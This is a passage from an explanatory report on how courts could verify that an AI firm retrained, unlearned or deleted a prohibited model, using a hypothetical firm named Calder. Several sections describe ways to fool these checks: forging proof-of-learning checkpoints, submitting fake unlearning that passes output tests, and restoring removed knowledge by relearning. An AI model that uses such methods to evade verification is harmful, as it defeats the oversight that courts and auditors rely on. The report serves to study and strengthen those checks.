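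Private code is safer in this respect because it probably isn't in a commercial coding model's training data, unless an employee pasted it into the tool and the supplier trained on the conversation. An examiner could also give the tool the first half of some distinctive passages from the original and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the second half, the passages were almost certainly in its training data, but it may still have learned the design even if it can't reproduce them. Calder plainly can't use its old model to write the training code for the new one, because that would mean running the model that the court told it to stop using.

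### Checking the training itself

Logs of data and settings are still only Calder's account of what it did. A training transcript lets a verifier test that account by repeating parts of the training. Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

During training, the firm saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between, its order, and the settings. It sends the verifier a hash of each saved file, so that it can't alter the files later. The verifier then picks a stretch of training, loads the weights *W*ₜ from its start, and repeats the recorded *k* steps. This produces weights *W*′ₜ₊ₖ, which the verifier compares with the weights *W*ₜ₊ₖ that the firm saved. The stretch passes if the distance between them is no more than a tolerance δ:

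‖*W*′ₜ₊ₖ − *W*ₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance is necessary because even honest training doesn't repeat exactly. Chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding.

Repeating all of the training would double the computation, so the verifier repeats only a sample. Suppose Calder's transcript has 1,000 stretches and ten of them are false. A verifier who repeats 20 at random will miss all ten about 82 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one requires repeating about 260 stretches, or roughly a quarter of the training. Picking suspicious stretches is more efficient. If Calder secretly swapped in its old weights partway through, the weights would jump, so Jia and colleagues have the verifier check the largest changes first. The verifier should also always check the starting weights, and a court could choose the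 random seed that generates them so that Calder can't.

Checkpoints also require a lot of storage. To resume training exactly, Calder has to save about 12 bytes per parameter, including running averages that the training software keeps. For 70 billion parameters, that is 840 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 840 terabytes for a thousand checkpoints. The verifier also needs suitable chips and access to the weights and data, so a neutral examiner would probably do the work on Calder's premises.

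Other researchers soon found ways to fake a transcript with less computation than honest training takes, which Jia and colleagues had hoped would be impossible. A cheater can start from the finished weights and construct a series of false checkpoints leading up to them, with steps small enough to stay within the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), which Jia co-wrote, showed that such attacks work under a range of settings and concluded that proving the scheme secure would require a better theory of how training behaves.

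Later work tries to close these gaps. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model briefly fits the examples it has just trained on especially well. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the data that Calder says it has just used, the transcript is suspect. The method can still miss a small amount of secretly added data. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the need for a tolerance. They had the trainer record how it rounded borderline numbers so that a verifier could round them the same way, and reproduced training exactly across three types of chip. The larger of their two test models had 117 million parameters, about one six-hundredth the size of Calder's.

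*Verde*, a 2025 system by Arun and colleagues, reduces the verifier's work in a different way. Several parties run the same training, using software that fixes the order of arithmetic. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation where they diverge and repeats only that one. This works if at least one party is honest. For Calder, it would mean paying an independent party to train the whole model a second time and giving that party access to the data.

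The most serious limit is that a verifier can use a transcript to check the calculation but not the origin of the data. Suppose Calder has the old model write a million answers, labels them as the work of human contractors, and trains on them from random weights. The verifier could repeat every step, get exactly the same result, and approve a distilled copy of the prohibited model. To catch this, the verifier would need evidence from outside the transcript, such as the contractors' invoices or logs showing that the old model was running when the answers were produced.

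Calder might also train a genuine replacement to show the examiner but sell a different model. To rule this out, the examiner would have to hash the final checkpoint, confirm that the product loads that file, and repeat the check after each update. These checks add to the cost of retraining, so a firm in Calder's position would much rather keep the old model and remove only the part the court objected to.

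## Can a capability be removed from a model without deleting the model?

A firm can remove the influence of particular data from a model by retraining the model without that data, or by retraining only the part that used it. Both methods give strong guarantees, but full retraining is expensive, and partial retraining requires planning before the first training run. Most firms would rather adjust the finished model or filter its answers. These cheaper methods can stop a model from giving forbidden answers, but they often leave much of the underlying knowledge in the weights, and later training can restore the capability.

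### Data, knowledge and abilities

Suppose Calder's training data included an elevator maker's confidential repair manuals, and a court orders Calder to remove them from the model. If the court means the data, Calder must undo whatever effect the manuals had on the weights. If it means the knowledge, the model must no longer be able to state what the manuals contain, such as the meaning of a fault code. If it means an ability, the model must no longer help anyone diagnose a broken elevator.

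Meeting one of these demands doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Technicians may have posted the fault codes on public forums, so a model trained without the manuals could still contain them. A model that contained none of the codes might still diagnose faults from general engineering principles.

An order could mean any of the three, because the laws behind such orders protect different things. A privacy regulator usually objects that a firm used data without consent, regardless of what the model learned from it. The Munich court in the GEMA case objected to lyrics that the model could reproduce. A government worried about weapons cares what the model can help people do, even if it was trained only on lawful documents.

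Specialists disagree about what "unlearn" means, so using the word would not settle the matter. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data and "unlearning" for removing a concept or behavior. Yoon, Jun and No's *Position* (2026), which shares its short title with the copyright paper discussed earlier, would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of data and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

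Their definition starts from all the training data *D*, the part to be removed *F*, and the remainder *R*. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. Unlearning is exact if the altered model Θ′ has the same probability distribution as Θᴿ, a model trained from scratch on *R*. It is approximate if the two distributions are merely close. One common measure of closeness requires that, for every set *S* of possible models,

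Pr[Θ′ ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[Θᴿ ∈ *S*] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ near zero, no outcome can be more than about 11 percent likelier for one model than for the other.

Under this definition, a model that has unlearned the manuals should still know the elevator codes if the forum posts are in *R*. The definition is much stricter when the data taught a general skill. Yoon, Jun and No consider a firm that trains its model on a competitor's step-by-step math solutions without permission. To unlearn the solutions, the model has to lose any general improvement in math that it gained from them, and refusing to answer the original problems is not enough.

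### Retraining all or part of the model

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" for removing data. Retraining Calder's model would take 17 days on a thousand chips, as calculated earlier, plus the work of finding every copy and excerpt of the manuals. The new model would also behave somewhat differently from the old one. Achille and colleagues warn that even small changes in training can disrupt software a firm has built around a model.

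Sharded training reduces the computation needed to remove data later. The firm splits its data into shards, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their outputs. To remove a document, it retrains only the sub-model that was trained on it. This gives as strong a guarantee as full retraining, because the other sub-models were never trained on the document. The best-known version, SISA, dates from 2021.

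If Calder had used 20 equal shards, removing one manual would take about 20 hours on its thousand chips instead of 17 days. But if it had scattered 100 manuals at random, the chance that a given shard received none would be 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent, so Calder would have to retrain nearly everything. If it had put all the manuals in one shard, it could drop that shard without retraining the others, though it would have had to guess before training which sources might cause trouble.

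Sharding also makes the product worse. Each sub-model learns from less data, and the firm has to run many of them to answer one question. Achille and colleagues reproduce results from seven image-classification tasks in which sharding cut the work of a removal to as little as 0.3 percent of full retraining, but with more errors. Newer designs reduce the trade-off by starting from a core model trained on uncontroversial data and keeping riskier data in small add-on modules. A firm that trained its model in the ordinary way can't use these methods, because it can't divide the finished weights into shards.

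### Adjusting the weights or blocking the answers

Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little more. Lee, Foote and colleagues describe three common approaches in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forbidden examples, making the model worse at predicting them, while continuing ordinary training on examples of what it should keep. It minimizes −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain), where *L* is the model's prediction error. Maximizing entropy trains the model to spread its guesses evenly on forbidden material. Representation misdirection, or RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals on forbidden text and is meant to leave its signals on other text unchanged.

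These methods require few resources. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, they needed less than 0.01 percent as much labeled data as the original training data. But they come with no proof that the resulting model resembles a retrained one. Methods with such proofs mostly come from simpler kinds of machine learning and are hard to apply to large language models.

Blocking a capability takes even less effort, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A filter can catch forbidden requests or answers, as Anthropic's classifier did in June 2026. Other methods intervene inside the model as it runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that redirects the internal signals of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 43.10 to 26.47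 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point.

Anyone with that model's weights could run it without the redirection and get the original score. Blocking therefore does not remove any data or knowledge, and it works only while the firm controls the weights and leaves the block on.

### The case against relying on unlearning

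*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known critique of unlearning as a legal remedy. It argues that policymakers confuse removing information from a model with suppressing it in the model's outputs, and expect one method to do both.

Suppression leaves the information in the weights, so it can't satisfy a law that requires a firm to remove the data. But removing data doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing the unwanted output. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character, but it did include people's own photographs of him. Removing more data to prevent this would mean deciding where to stop, and could leave the model unable to draw other cartoon mice.

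Removing knowledge from a model also does not control how people use the model. A user can paste the missing information into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed. An answer that is harmless by itself can also supply the last piece of a harmful plan. Both removal and suppression can damage capabilities that the firm meant to keep.

A court may care only about what users can obtain, and Bogen and colleagues largely accept this. They think suppression is often what people want, and that it may be adequate where the law requires reasonable efforts. But they object to treating it as proof that the information is gone.

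They also predicted that technical solutions were unlikely to improve significantly soon. That prediction has held up less well, because some newer methods are clearly more durable. But better methods wouldn't answer the point about CommonCanvas, since a model can still learn the same thing from other data even if one set is removed perfectly.

### Does removed knowledge come back?

Even if a firm is honest, it matters whether the removal lasts. Companies routinely fine-tune their models after release, and if fine-tuning restores the forbidden knowledge, a firm could violate the ban without noticing.

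Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small open-weight models in *Not All Change Is Damage*. After unlearning, they fine-tuned some copies on 1,000 ordinary instructions that contained none of the forgotten material, and others on a tenth of the forgotten material. They tested the second group on the rest of that material. The table shows some results. For questions about real people, which were multiple-choice, the score is the percentage answered correctly. For questions about invented authors, it measures how much of the correct answer the model reproduces. The figures after further training are the highest from several runs.

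| Model and forgotten facts | Method | Original | After unlearning | After ordinary training | After training on a tenth of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, real people | Gradient difference | 91.92 | 0.00 | 33.33 | 48.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, real people | RMU | 91.92 | 0.00 | 14.29 | 52.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, real people | Negative preference optimization | 91.92 | 0.00 | 8.19 | 8.46 |
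| Qwen3-4B, real people | Gradient difference | 85.66 | 0.00 | 21.83 | 26.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, invented authors | RMU | 92.16 | 14.55 | 20.89 | 89.07 |

A model that had never learned the facts would get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so a model that scores zero is probably avoiding the correct answers. Part of the rebound after ordinary training could therefore be guessing rather than recovered knowledge. The last column is stronger evidence of recovered knowledge, because in the final row a tenth of the material was enough to bring back nearly all of the rest.

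Negative preference optimization, which trains a model to disfavor the forbidden answers, resisted relearning best of the methods in the table, but it also cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 89.22 to 56.25 on facts the model was supposed to keep. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which methods that resist relearning also make the model less useful.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that a model can regain forgotten answers after training on harmless-looking questions that have the same format as the forgotten ones but are about different people or things. An order that only barred Calder from further training on elevator documents would therefore leave some of the risk of recovery.

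In these experiments, a model trained on forbidden facts may be learning them afresh. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces this problem by training on 80 percent of the forgotten facts and testing on the other 20 percent, chosen to overlap as little as possible. With a version of RMU, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions rose from 28.0 to 50.5 percent. With a more robust combination of methods, accuracy on biology questions rose only from 22.8 to 26.4 percent. The methods don't explain the whole gap between these results, because the subjects also differ, but the cybersecurity result is good evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

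Compression, which firms use to make models cheaper to run, can undo unlearning too. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose those values are evenly spaced between −0.08 and 0.08, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.030 to 0.031. Both numbers round to about 0.027, so compression erases the change. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the two numbers stay distinct. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found this pattern in Llama-2-7B on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. Many unlearning methods changed the weights so little that 4-bit compression erased the changes, while 8-bit compression mostly preserved their effect.

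Researchers have made more progress on this problem. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on the same benchmark. After 4-bit compression, the model's score for remembering facts from the news articles it was meant to forget rose from 19.37 to 28.80, but its score for the books it was meant to forget fell from 30.90 to 25.48. *KUDA* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also report methods whose effects largely survive 4-bit compression.

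However, a model can pass a compression test and still retain the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an experiment in which unlearning cut the accuracy of Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 78.90 to zero on the material it was meant to forget. Compression, trick prompts and hints did not bring the knowledge back, but further training raised accuracy to 78.21.

### More durable removal

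Lee and colleagues studied why unlearned knowledge returns. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean. Judged by its outputs, as is usual, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean text, the originally bilingual one learned the language much faster. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even though one would regain a prohibited capability with much less training.

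The researchers then trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it was copying. This suggested a practical method. A firm first suppresses the ability in its old model, then distills that model into a new one. The new model learns from the old one's answers, which no longer display the ability, and does not inherit the weights that still support the ability.

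Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly. If θ stands for the weights after unlearning and *N* for random noise, the new model starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where α sets how much of the old model to wipe out and β sets the strength of the noise. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. That result comes from small models on language and arithmetic tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88 percent. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation they could afford, which seems plausible but needs testing at full scale.

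Calder would have to run the old model to distill it into a new one, and an order that covers derivative models might require Calder to destroy the new model, however little elevator knowledge it retained. Calder would need the court's permission before starting.

Filtering the data before training avoids that problem. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in some versions a small classifier then reviewed some of these so that harmless ones could be kept. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the models did as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data.

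The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the forbidden subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the effects of a leading method that altered a finished model. *DETER* (2026) describes later work by Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering tokens preserved more of what the model should keep and worked better as models grew.

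Filtering still has the limits that Bogen and colleagues described. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. And filtering is inexpensive only for a firm that is about to train a model anyway.

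Methods that alter a finished model are improving. Li and colleagues proposed one that lets a copy of the model relearn the forbidden facts, records how the weights changed, and trains the real model to keep the facts suppressed even after the same change. Added to an unlearning method called gradient difference on Llama-3.2-3B, it cut recovery after ordinary training from 33.33 to 9.88, and recovery after training on a tenth of the facts from 48.13 to 11.11. The model also became better at learning new tasks, so it had not become resistant to all training. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that neither compression nor harmless further training raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving hazardous biology answers by more than 0.1 points.

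These methods improve on those of 2024, but they have only been shown to resist the kinds of training that the researchers tried. *When Forgotten Facts Return* cites a 2026 proof that if a method only slows relearning, someone can design further training that defeats it and restores the original relearning speed with modest effort. This is a serious weakness if Calder wants the ability back, because it has the weights and knows which method it used. It matters less if the concern is that an honest Calder might restore the knowledge by accident.

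### Could a court accept unlearning instead of deletion?

If the order protects data, approximate unlearning is a poor substitute for deletion. Wording like the FTC's covers any model that the forbidden data contributed to, and a model still fits that description after further training. Retraining without the data, or dropping the shard that contains it, would meet the purpose of such an order.

A court could choose a less demanding standard. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), share Wilf-Townsend's view that the remedy should be proportionate, and propose unlearning as a partial remedy alongside other protections. They suggest exact or certified methods for legally significant removals, and lighter filters for everyday safety. Bogen and colleagues would have judges ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, without expecting perfect results. A lower standard makes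 sense if a few unlawful documents had little effect on a very expensive model. It is less persuasive if the firm took the data deliberately and built its main product on it, because unlearning would let the firm keep most of the benefit.

Blocking may be enough for an order that covers only outputs, but not for one like the GEMA order, which also covers lyrics stored in the weights. If an order concerns a dangerous ability, a court would have good reason to require that the removal survive further training, especially if the firm plans to release the weights.

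Any order that accepts unlearning should also cover the original model. Unlearning produces a new file of weights and leaves the old one in place, so Calder would still have to delete the original, its checkpoints and the cloud backup. The order should also require new tests after each round of fine-tuning or compression, because results from the day of the unlearning may not hold for the model customers are using a month later.

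The most sensible compromise may be for a court to let Calder keep selling an unlearned model for a fixed period, on condition that Calder trains its next model from scratch without the manuals. Calder would avoid an immediate shutdown, and the court would have to rely on the weaker evidence only until the replacement was ready.

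## Can an outsider check that a model has unlearned something?

An outsider can sometimes show that unlearning failed, but showing that it worked is much harder. Most tests check only a model's answers, and in a November 2026 study, false claims of unlearning passed such tests about 97 percent of the time. A test of the model's internal activity did far better, but it requires comparison with the original model, which a court may have ordered the firm to destroy. Even with full access to the weights, an outsider can't prove which data the firm trained on.

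### The formal standard

Suppose Calder says that it has unlearned the elevator manuals. The ideal comparison is a reference model, which is trained without them. Under the formal standard, which uses the measure of closeness given earlier, unlearning must be at most exp(ε) times as likely as retraining to produce any given kind of model, and vice versa, apart from a small allowance δ for exceptions. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines a method as (ε, δ)-certified if it meets this standard no matter which training data it has to remove.

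ε can be judged by how well someone could guess whether a model was unlearned or retrained, if each were equally likely. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) gives a lower bound of (2 − 2δ)/(exp(ε) + 1) on the sum of the guesser's two error rates. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, even the best guesser is right at most 52.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The limit rises to 73 percent when ε is 1 and to 99.3 percent when ε is 5, so a firm that advertises certified unlearning with ε at 5 is promising very little.

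The standard applies to a procedure that could be run many times, so a single file of weights can't pass or fail it. To apply it to Calder, an outsider needs either a mathematical proof about Calder's procedure or a reference model to compare with the result. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) describes an audit that uses a reference model. The auditor has the firm fully retrain a model on the remaining data, then compares its accuracy on the deleted data with the unlearned model's. The unlearned model passes if the difference is small enough. The study used simple linear models, which take little compute to retrain. For Calder, the audit would take 17 days on a thousand chips and produce a properly retrained model, so Calder would no longer need the unlearned one.

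### Behavioral and parametric checks

A reference model seldom exists, so most checks look for indirect signs of unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), divides these checks into behavioral checks, which examine how a model responds to inputs, and parametric checks, which examine its weights or quantities computed from them. Checks of internal activity, the signals that pass between a model's layers as it runs, are closer to parametric checks.

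| Check | What the auditor needs | Does it need a reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The probabilities behind the model's answers, the deleted data, and similar data the model never saw | Not in its simplest form, but the more accurate versions need many |
| Planted markers | Black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), and markers in the data before training | No |
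| Comparing weights or gradients | Weight access to the original and unlearned models, and the deleted data | No, but it needs the original |
| Comparing internal activity | Both models running in software that shows their internal signals, and the deleted data | No, but it needs the original |
| Replaying the training record | Saved checkpoints, the data, the settings and suitable chips | No |

### Testing the answers

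Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. It works because models usually predict text they were trained on a little better than similar text they weren't. Suppose the elevator maker has other manuals that it never released. Calder's original model gives the correct next word an average probability of 30 percent in the manuals it was trained on, and 20 percent in the unreleased ones. If the unlearned model scores 20 percent on both, the test has found no trace of the training. If it still scores 30 and 20, the manuals are probably still affecting it. If it scores 1 percent on the manuals it was trained on and 20 percent on the unreleased ones, it has learned to avoid the first set, because a model never trained on either would score about the same on both.

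The lowest score is therefore not the best one. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports membership scores for models that had to forget one category of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. The original model scored 0.816. A model retrained without that category scored 0.308, while several unlearning methods scored close to zero. One method, Boundary Expand, would have passed an accuracy test, because the model could no longer identify any of the forgotten photos, but it would have failed a membership test with a score of 0.994. Xue and colleagues warn that when tests disagree in this way, a provider could report only the ones it passed.

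An auditor can also use membership inference to test an unlearning method rather than one finished model. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), the auditor divides some of the data into batches and picks half of them at random. The auditor trains a model on the picked batches and the data outside the batches, makes it unlearn the picked batches, and then tries to guess from the resulting model which batches were in the training data. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be no better than chance. After many repetitions, the auditor can calculate a lower bound on the method's true ε with 95 percent confidence.

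On CIFAR-100, training a model further on the data it was supposed to keep gave a lower bound for ε of more than 80. Another method, whose proof of certification assumed a simpler kind of model, had a lower bound of 142.5, the highest in the study. A guesser is almost always right even when ε is 5, so both methods failed badly.

A low bound is much less informative. One certified method produced bounds near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set its guaranteed ε at 100,000, which is too high to guarantee anything. Bounds also varied with the data. A method that makes the model worse at predicting the forgotten examples had a bound of about 80 on the photos but only 0.17 on text from Shakespeare. The audit can therefore refute a claim of unlearning but can't confirm one. It also takes a lot of computing, because the auditor has to repeat the training. The tests of uncertified methods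 used 50 runs for calibration and ten for evaluation. Sixty training runs of Calder's model would take nearly three years on its thousand chips.

Planted markers take less work. Before handing over its data, the owner adds something distinctive that a model could have learned only from that data. The elevator maker might invent 20 fault codes and randomly give each one of ten possible meanings. A model that had never been trained on the codes would get about two of them right by chance, and would get eight or more right only about once in 2,400 tries. Because the owner can calculate these odds, nobody needs a reference model. But the owner has to plant the codes before training, when it may have no reason to expect a dispute. A model that can no longer give the meanings of the invented codes may also still give the correct meanings of the real ones.

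### Looking inside the model

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, compared checks of both kinds. They trained image classifiers on three datasets, two of everyday objects and one of faces. Each unlearning request covered either a whole category or person, or 10 percent of the images. They carried out the requests with six methods, including full retraining and sharded training. They also made false submissions, in which a model's answers made it look as if it had unlearned the data although its internal computation was intact. They ran each check in 1,000 audits for each combination of dataset, type of request and method.

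A check called RUV feeds the deleted images to both the original and unlearned models. It measures which internal units respond, how far the internal signals move, which other images the model treats as similar, and how well each deleted image still fits in with others of its kind. It repeats these measurements on images the firm was allowed to keep, so that ordinary changes to the whole model don't count as unlearning. A model passes if at least two of the four measures change more for the deleted images than for the kept ones, by more than chance would explain.

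The table shows the results for requests to forget individual images, averaged across the three collections.

| Check | What it examines | Genuine submissions passed | False submissions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answers are correct | 86% | 99% |
| LiRA | Membership inference | 87% | 96% |
| TAPE | Changes in the output probabilities | 90% | 98% |
| TruVRF | How strongly the deleted data would push the weights in further training | 84% | 20% |
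| RUV | Internal activity | 95% | 0.2% |

All three output checks passed false submissions more often than genuine ones, so a pass was no evidence of unlearning under this kind of deception. TruVRF did better, but it passed about 84 percent of false submissions when the request was to forget a whole category. For those requests, RUV passed 0.5 percent of false submissions and 98.9 percent of genuine ones.

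RUV also makes mistakes. It failed about 4 percent of the models that the researchers had fully retrained without the requested images, which would be a false alarm for a firm that had done everything a court could ask. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the requested images before retraining, RUV still passed 65 percent of the models, or 84 percent if the request was for a whole category.

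The study also counts a submission as genuine if the firm ran an unlearning method, even if the method did not remove everything. Some of the six methods are approximate, and these often leave knowledge in the weights. A pass is therefore better evidence that the firm ran a method on the right data than that the data's influence is gone.

RUV requires the original model, the deleted data, and software that accurately reports the internal signals, but not the weights or training logs. If Calder has already destroyed the original, nobody can run the check, which is another reason for a neutral examiner to keep a sealed copy. Zhou and colleagues also leave open how to confirm that the model under examination is the one customers use, and they have not yet extended RUV to models that generate text.

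An older proposal, *Near-Optimal Procedures for Model Discrimination with Non-Disclosure Properties* (Ostrovskii, Ndaoud and colleagues, 2020), would not require the auditor to have access to the model. The firm calculates how well its model fits two samples, one from the data with the deleted items and one from the data without them. The auditor sees only the two scores and decides which dataset the model fits better. This protects trade secrets well, but the auditor has to trust the firm under investigation to compute the scores correctly.

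### Evidence that the provider builds in

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning easier to audit by designing the evidence in advance. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods for language models and found that none met all four of its criteria: forgetting the right material, keeping the rest, hiding from outsiders what had been forgotten, and leaving the provider with evidence of the deletion.

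Their evidence is a gap between the original model's predictions and the unlearned model's. For each word of an answer (strictly, each token), the provider computes

log *p*(original) − log *p*(unlearned)

and averages the results. If the original gave every word a probability of 30 percent and the unlearned model gives 3 percent, the gap is about 2.3. It should be large for the deleted data and close to zero for everything else. Three of the methods did not reliably produce this pattern, so Tiwary and colleagues trained those models further until the gap for the deleted data approached 6, which corresponds to a probability about 400 times lower than before.

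The extra training makes the gap poor independent proof. A provider that trains a model to show a particular sign of deletion will find that sign, whatever else remains in the weights. The second part of the system is an even bigger problem for a deletion order. The original model drafts each answer to a customer's question, and the system rejects the draft if the gap is too large. Calder could perhaps use such a system to comply with an output ban, but under a model deletion order it would still be running the model it was supposed to destroy.

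*TrustErase* is a scheme for image classifiers that gives an outside authority something specific to check. The firm leaves the main weights alone and adds a small set of adjustments, which are the product of three matrices (grids of numbers), *B* × *C* × *A*. The middle one, *C*, is the "passport". During training, the firm pairs each passport with a category to forget, so that changing the passport changes which category the model fails to recognize. Before releasing the model, it splits the chosen passport into two factors and blends them into the outer matrices, which become *B*′ and *A*′. Customers can't read the passport from these. An authority that holds the private *A* and *B* can recover it by calculating

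*Ĉ* = *B*⁺ × *B*′ × *A*′ × *A*⁺

where *B*⁺ and *A*⁺ are pseudoinverses, which approximately undo multiplication by *B* and *A*. If *Ĉ* is close enough to the passport for "forget category 7", the authority certifies that the released model has that setting. It can also run the model on test images to see whether it behaves as expected.

This is good evidence about the setting of the released model, and it requires neither a reference model nor the deleted data. But it doesn't show that the firm has lost the ability to recognize category 7, because the firm trained the private matrices to work with every passport, and anyone who has them can choose a passport that brings the category back. The scheme is therefore better suited to an order about what a released product may do than to an order to remove data. A firm also has to build it in before release, so it can't help with a model already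 in use, such as Calder's.

Xue and colleagues report weaknesses in both families of checks, and a provider that is determined to pass can defeat some of them.

### One set of weights, two possible histories

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with or without the disputed data can produce the same weights. If so, no inspection of the weights, however thorough, can prove whether the data was used.

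At each step of training, the software takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. Thudi and colleagues proved that if a firm can use large enough batches and draw as much data as it likes, two datasets with no examples in common can produce weights that match to within any chosen tolerance. In experiments on a small network that reads handwritten digits, they found substitute batches whose effect on the weights differed from that of the originals by about a millionth.

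This is a serious problem for any definition of unlearning based only on the finished weights. If Calder's current weights could have come from training without the manuals, such a definition implies that Calder has already unlearned them and doesn't have to change anything. The certified standard avoids this result because it describes a procedure, but someone still has to confirm that Calder followed it.

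The objection matters most when an order concerns data. A privacy regulator that wants to know whether Calder used certain people's records has to find out how the model was trained, whereas a court can test whether a model can diagnose a broken elevator without knowing how the model acquired that ability.

A training record doesn't prove that a model has unlearned something either. In proof-of-learning, which Jia helped to invent, a verifier repeats parts of the training from saved checkpoints. The method was meant to expose a thief who has only the finished model and would have to invent its whole training history. A firm that falsely claims to have unlearned something already has the true record, so it would have to change only the steps that involved the disputed data. A record that passes the check therefore shows a plausible history, which may not be the real one.

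Later work suggests that the practical danger is smaller than the theory implies. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors in records altered by the known methods with the variation between repeated runs of honest training. The errors were usually several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful verifier would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with a proof that suitable substitute data are extremely rare, but the proof doesn't rule out a firm finding some through a deliberate search.

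Setting the tolerance is also difficult. In one of Suliman and colleagues' tests, repeating a training step on the same type of chip gave an error of about 10⁻⁸, while a different type gave errors of up to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the limit at 10⁻⁸ would wrongly accuse an honest firm that had trained on other chips. Using the original hardware and fixing the order of its arithmetic eliminated the error. Their largest network had fewer than 6 million parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to a model the size of Calder's.

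### Auditing the process

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a firm can make about unlearning is that it used a particular algorithm. An auditor then has to establish that the algorithm removes the data's influence, as retraining or a method with a valid proof would, and that the firm ran it on the right data.

For the second, a firm could use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data involved. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning, with defenses against two published ways of faking a training history. Such a proof would suit a firm that can't show an auditor its weights or its customers' records. But as with a training transcript, the main limit is that the auditor still needs separate evidence of where the data came from. Checking a large training run is also expensive,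 so Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could do it on behalf of the public.

Test results are still useful alongside evidence about the process. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes certificates that combine a formal claim with empirical results, and finds these results most useful when removal is only approximate. If Calder's records show that it ran a suitable method but the model can still produce the elevator maker's invented fault codes, either the records are wrong or the method failed.

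A process audit is much easier if the auditor is there from the start. If Calder unlearned the manuals before anyone was watching, a court has only Calder's records of what it did. But the court could have a neutral examiner redo the work, since approximate unlearning takes little computing power. The examiner would check that the hash of the sealed copy of the original model matches the one recorded on the day of the order, then run the method on that copy to unlearn the manuals. The examiner would know how the new version was made, and the court could require Calder to use it in place of its own.

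## Can tests show that one model descends from another?

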